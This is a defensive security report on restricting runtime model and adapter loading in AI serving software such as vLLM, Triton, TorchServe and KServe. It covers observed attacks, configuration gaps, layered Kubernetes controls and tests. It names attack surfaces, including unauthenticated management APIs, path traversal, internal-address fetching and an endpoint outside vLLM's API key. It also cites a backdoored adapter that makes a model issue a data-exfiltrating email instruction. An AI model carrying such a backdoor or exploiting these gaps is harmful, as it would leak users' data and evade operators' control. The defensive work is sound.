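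Attackers have also tried to misuse model management on Ollama. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026) ran decoys in cloud and university networks for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated searches for servers and models. The rest included abuse of model management and attempts to use file paths to get outside the permitted directory or to make the server contact other addresses. TorchServe, Triton and KServe have all had flaws that would allow one or both of the last two kinds of attack.

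Attacks on working systems have been confirmed for other AI software. Ray, which spreads AI jobs across many machines, has no login on its control interface by design, and its developers expect operators to put it behind a firewall. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers exploited that interface on a large scale. TorchServe's maintainers made an argument similar to that of Ray's developers when they left users to configure the allowlist.

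In April 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, another server for language models, about 12 hours after its publication, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) explains that the flaw was in a function that fetches images and did not check for internal network addresses, so it did not involve loading models. The case shows that attackers now watch for new flaws in model servers, and that an operator who updates once a month may patch too late.

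### Which rates can anyone calculate?

Of the rates an operator or regulator might want, only one has both a count and a total, and it measures access without a login, not runtime loading.

| Rate | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM services that answer without a login | 10 of 362 sampled in April 2025 | A reliable way to recognise vLLM |
| vLLM servers with the runtime LoRA switch on | Guides and templates that turn it on | Any count |
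| TorchServe servers with a reachable management API | "Thousands", from 2023 | The total number of servers, and a count since 0.11.1 |
| TorchServe servers with an open allowlist | The default value | A test of the setting on real servers |
| Triton servers in EXPLICIT mode | The default value and NVIDIA's quick-start | Any count |
| KServe clusters where ordinary users can deploy models | Nothing | Any count |
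| Attacks that succeed | Attempts against decoys | Reports from victims |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A researcher could estimate how many reachable vLLM servers have the LoRA switch on by checking whether the adapter endpoints exist, without loading anything. Triton's mode would be harder to check, because the clearest sign of it is how the server answers a load request, and sending such requests to other people's servers could break the law or disrupt a service.

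KServe's main control is the permissions inside each cluster, which no outside scan can detect. Cloud providers and companies that manage clusters for others could count how many of their customers use each setting for these permissions, Triton's modes and vLLM's switch.

Any scan of the public internet would also miss servers on private networks, such as those that operators start from the AIBrix template. Employees, other programs in the cluster, and attackers who have already broken in could misuse such a server. Measuring how often this happens would require internal records, such as audit results and incident reports, which few organisations publish.

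## Which combination of settings restricts loading effectively?

For a fixed set of models, the strongest arrangement is to turn runtime loading off and deliver the models as container images, so that the model server needs no outgoing network access. A service that loads customers' adapters while running can't turn loading off, but its operator can restrict loading to a single internal program that checks every adapter first.

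| Layer | Fixed models | Customers' adapters | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime loading | Off | Open to one internal program | Unsafe defaults and copied templates |
| Gateway | Inference endpoints only | Chat endpoint only | Uncovered routes on the server's port |
| Outgoing connections | None | None from the model server | Downloads that another control failed to stop |
| Digest and signature | Kubernetes checks them | The internal program checks them | Files that someone changed after approval |
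| Admission rules | On every pod and model service | On adapter resources, where they exist | Misconfiguration by deployers |

Red Hat's September 2026 article covers most of these layers but describes the company's own products on its OpenShift AI platform. The Kubernetes project documents the same mechanisms and contradicts Red Hat on some points. Independent advice on signing is harder to find. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends a particular signing format, and one of the paper's editors also chairs the project that develops the tool for that format.

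### Fixed models with loading off

Suppose a bank runs a fraud model on Triton and a language model with two in-house adapters on vLLM. Both servers run on Kubernetes, and the models change about once a month.

The operator starts Triton in NONE mode, leaves vLLM's runtime LoRA switch and developer mode off, and names both adapters in vLLM's start command. NONE is Triton's default, but writing it into the start command helps reviewers notice if it is later changed.

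Someone may still turn loading back on, for example by copying a template. Red Hat describes three checks for the vLLM switch that allows loading. The first rejects container images whose build file mentions the switch, the second blocks any pod that sets it, and the third searches for it across all of a company's clusters.

The check on pods is the most useful, because every vLLM server on Kubernetes runs in a pod, whichever tool created it. Red Hat's sample applies this check only in namespaces with a certain label, so it would not cover a server elsewhere. The sample for all clusters examines only ServingRuntime resources, so it would miss the switch in an InferenceService or in an ordinary Deployment like the one in AIBrix's template. It also only reports violations unless the operator changes it to enforce the rule.

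### What a gateway blocks

A gateway is a proxy that receives users' requests and forwards only the ones it permits. vLLM recommends listing the permitted endpoints and blocking everything else. The bank's gateway would forward chat requests to vLLM and inference requests for the fraud model to Triton.

A list of permitted endpoints is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks routes the operator doesn't know about. These include `/invocations`, which vLLM's API key doesn't cover, and any endpoint a later version adds. vLLM also accepts endpoint plugins, which can add routes under any path. A faulty or malicious plugin can take over a permitted path, and the gateway would then forward requests to the plugin. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them in `VLLM_PLUGINS`.

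A gateway doesn't stop an attacker inside the cluster from connecting directly to the server. A NetworkPolicy, a Kubernetes firewall rule for pods, can restrict those connections. Red Hat's sample policy is meant to admit only the gateway, but its list of sources has one entry for pods with the gateway's label and another for every pod in namespaces labelled `redhat-ods-applications`. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod needs to match only one entry, so the sample admits both groups. Putting both conditions in one entry would require a pod to meet both.

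According to Kubernetes, pods can't block connections from within themselves or from the machine they run on. A compromised sidecar (a helper container) in the vLLM pod can therefore still reach vLLM, although Red Hat also writes that the rule stops such sidecars. Red Hat makes the same claim about developers who use `kubectl port-forward` to open a tunnel to a pod, but the tunnel probably gets through because it enters through that machine. The operator has to limit who may open tunnels and keep unnecessary containers out of the pod.

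A NetworkPolicy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it, and most plugins can't apply it to pods that use the host's network directly. NVIDIA's quick-start for Triton runs the Docker container on the host's network, so an operator who carries that setting over to Kubernetes could lose the policy's protection.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Kubernetes lets pods connect to any address by default. An operator can add a policy that denies all outgoing connections, then permit the necessary ones. These restrictions would have stopped vLLM from fetching another repository's code when its remote-code flag failed. NVIDIA also recommends outbound limits for Triton, to contain the damage when the server fails to validate a request.

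The limits are hard to combine with KServe's storage initializer. Kubernetes applies the same network rules to every container in a pod, so if the initializer can reach a storage service, the model server can too. The rules also match network addresses and ports, not web addresses, so they can't allow the bank's bucket and block a stranger's bucket at the same cloud provider if both use the same network addresses.

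Mounting the model as a container image avoids both problems. *KEP-4639* (2024), Kubernetes' design document for this feature, explains that Kubernetes' own software on the machine requests the image before the container starts. The pod itself downloads nothing, so the bank can deny all of the pod's outgoing connections. The servers can still answer users, because Kubernetes allows replies to permitted incoming connections.

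The sample network policy in Red Hat's article covers only incoming connections. An operator who copies it therefore has no limit on outgoing connections, although the article says the policy blocks a malicious adapter from sending data out.

Even a correct limit on the vLLM pod's outgoing traffic might not have stopped the data theft in Kaplan's demonstration, because the model only writes the instruction to send an email. The application that runs the email tool sends the email, so that application needs its own limits on outgoing traffic.

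### Pinning by digest and checking signatures

The bank's configuration identifies each model image by its digest instead of a tag. An attacker who steals the password to the bank's image registry could upload a new image and move the tag to it, but the bank's pods would still use the approved model.

Unlike a digest, a signature can show who produced the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format made for models, which are often folders of large files.

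1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an account.
3. Before anyone uses the model, a verification tool checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.
4. The tool hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

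If someone adds an `auto_map` entry to a signed `config.json`, the hashes no longer match and verification fails. But if the signed file already points to Python code in another repository, the signature doesn't cover that code.

An attacker can also make a valid signature with their own account, so the operator has to specify whose signature to accept. IBM's instructions for verifying one of its models give the expected signer's exact email address.

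Many models have no signature to check. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a conference talk by two Red Hat engineers (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026), says signing and verification of AI models "almost never" happens, but gives no figure. NVIDIA, however, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The bank can review an unsigned model and sign it itself, but that signature would show only that the bank approved the model, not where the model came from.

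CoSAI advises checking a model's signature right after downloading the model and again just before loading it. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a tool for the second check. The tool adds an init container that verifies the model, and the model server doesn't start if verification fails. It checks only pods with a certain label, so a deployer can avoid the check by leaving the label out. Sigstore described the tool as an early alpha version that checks models on mounted volumes.

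For models packaged as images, the bank can instead use Kyverno, a policy tool that can require images to be signed by a particular build process. KEP-4639 warns that existing image policies need updating to recognise images mounted as volumes. An older policy might check the server's image but not the model's.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. Google (2025) says its signing library is meant to let users confirm that a model is exactly what its developers created, but those developers could have built in a backdoor. Someone inside the company could also alter a model between training and signing, which is why CoSAI advises signing as early as possible.

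Pinning also slows updates, because each new version needs a review, a new digest in the configuration and new pods. Doing this once a month is little work for the bank, but an urgent correction to a model has to go through the same steps.

### Admission rules on model sources

Kubernetes can check each request to create or change a resource and refuse those that break a rule. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a built-in way to do this. The operator writes a policy containing the rule, and a binding that sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks the rule.

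The bank could use this rule for pods, with its own registry's address:

```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
  !has(v.image) || v.image.reference.matches(
    '^registry[.]bank[.]example/models/[^@]+@sha256:[a-f0-9]{64}$'))
```

It rejects any pod that mounts an image from another registry or without a digest. It doesn't restrict other sources, so the bank also needs rules for the addresses in KServe's InferenceService and TrainedModel resources. A deployer could also put a model inside an ordinary container image, so the bank should limit where ordinary images come from too.

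A correct rule can still fail to block requests. Kubernetes doesn't enforce a policy that has no binding, and a binding set only to `Warn` or `Audit` reports a request that breaks the rule but lets it through. If the policy's `failurePolicy` is `Ignore`, requests also pass when Kubernetes can't evaluate the rule.

Other admission tools have similar settings. Kyverno's *Validate Rules* describes an `Audit` setting that records violations without blocking them. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a controller that, by default, checks only namespaces that have opted in. Reporting without blocking helps show what a new rule would break, but the operator has to remember to turn blocking on afterwards.

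### Customers' adapters, loaded while running

Now suppose a company serves one base model to 300 customers, each with an adapter that may change at any time.

KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* describes a safer design for smaller services. The operator lists the adapters in a resource, and vLLM loads them all at start-up with runtime loading off. But KServe suggests keeping adapters to about 1% of the model's GPU memory and estimates 50 to 500 MB for each, so a 100 GB model would have room for only 2 to 20. Each change to the list would also require new pods, so this company needs runtime loading.

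Red Hat's rule against using vLLM's switch in production would block this service, but vLLM's security page permits the switch if only trusted administrators can reach the load endpoint. The company can make an exception for one namespace and keep the rule everywhere else.

An internal program, here called the adapter manager, handles each new adapter:

1. The customer uploads the adapter to storage that the model server can't read.
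2. The manager accepts the adapter only if its weights are in the safetensors format, and then tests its behaviour.
3. It signs the files and copies them to a folder named after their hash. The model server has read-only access to that folder.
4. It verifies the signature again and asks the server to load the folder under a name that the manager chose.

Customers never supply a path or call the load endpoint. But vLLM uses the same port for chat and loading, so the firewall has to let both the public gateway and the manager reach that port. If someone misconfigures the gateway, customers may be able to load adapters.

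NVIDIA's Dynamo suits this service better because a firewall rule can allow only the manager to reach its separate load port, even if the gateway fails. If the manager uses the `file://` addresses listed in Dynamo's guide, the workers don't need internet access to fetch adapters.

The gateway also has to check that each customer is allowed to use the adapter they request. vLLM's API keys don't tie customers to particular adapters, so without this check one customer could use another's adapter by sending its name.

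Kubernetes can't pin or verify an adapter that arrives after the pod has started, so the manager has to do both. Red Hat describes the adapter in one example as pinned by digest, but the path ends in a version number, `approved-v1.2.3`, and the command doesn't check the files against a hash. Someone who can write to the folder could therefore replace the files.

Merging an adapter into the base model or compressing the weights changes the model's files, so the old signature no longer matches. Ayushi and Sharma list both cases among the remaining problems. CoSAI recommends signing the model again after each deliberate change.

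For the behaviour tests, Red Hat suggests prompts that shouldn't lead to tool use and prompts with confidential-looking content. Such tests could miss a backdoor like Kaplan's unless one of the prompts was about drug research.

Admission rules can't check a load request that goes straight to the model server, because the request never passes through Kubernetes. With Dynamo, the manager can create a `DynamoModel` resource for each adapter, and an admission rule can check the source address in it. This works only if the firewall allows only Dynamo's controller to reach the load port.

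The manager is the weak point of this design because anyone who takes it over can approve and load any adapter. Keeping the signing key in a separate service that signs only adapters that have passed a test would make this harder.

### Tests for a refused load

A server can return an error and still carry out part of a load. Before version 0.11.0, for example, TorchServe could return an error for a forbidden archive but keep a copy. The operator should therefore check what changed on the server after each attempt. Sending a similar request that ought to succeed will show whether the test reached the right server.

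These tests need only harmless models and a copy of the production setup.

| Control | What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| TorchServe registration off | Register an archive | Error 405, and no new file in the model store |
| Triton in NONE mode | Ask Triton to load a model by name | An error, and no change in the loaded models |
| vLLM runtime switch off | Ask vLLM to load an adapter | A "not found" error, and no new name in the model list |
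| Gateway | Call the load endpoint and `/invocations` from outside | The gateway refuses, and the server's log shows no request |
| Incoming firewall rule | Connect to the server from an unrelated pod | The connection fails |
| Outgoing firewall rule | Connect to a public website from the server's pod | The connection fails |
| Signature check | Deploy a signed model after changing one byte, then one that a different account signed | Neither model server starts |
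| Admission rule | Create a service with a model from an unapproved source | Kubernetes names the policy that denied the request |
| Adapter manager | Change an approved adapter's files, then request loading | The manager refuses, and the model list stays the same |

The operator can test an admission rule without creating anything by adding `--dry-run=server` to the `kubectl apply` command. Kubernetes may take some time to apply a new firewall policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime may be unprotected, so the operator should wait, create a new pod and test again.

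The operator should run these tests with every upgrade, since a new version can add endpoints or change defaults. The tests show only that ordinary requests fail and wouldn't have found the bypass of vLLM's API key, so the operator also needs to install security updates promptly.
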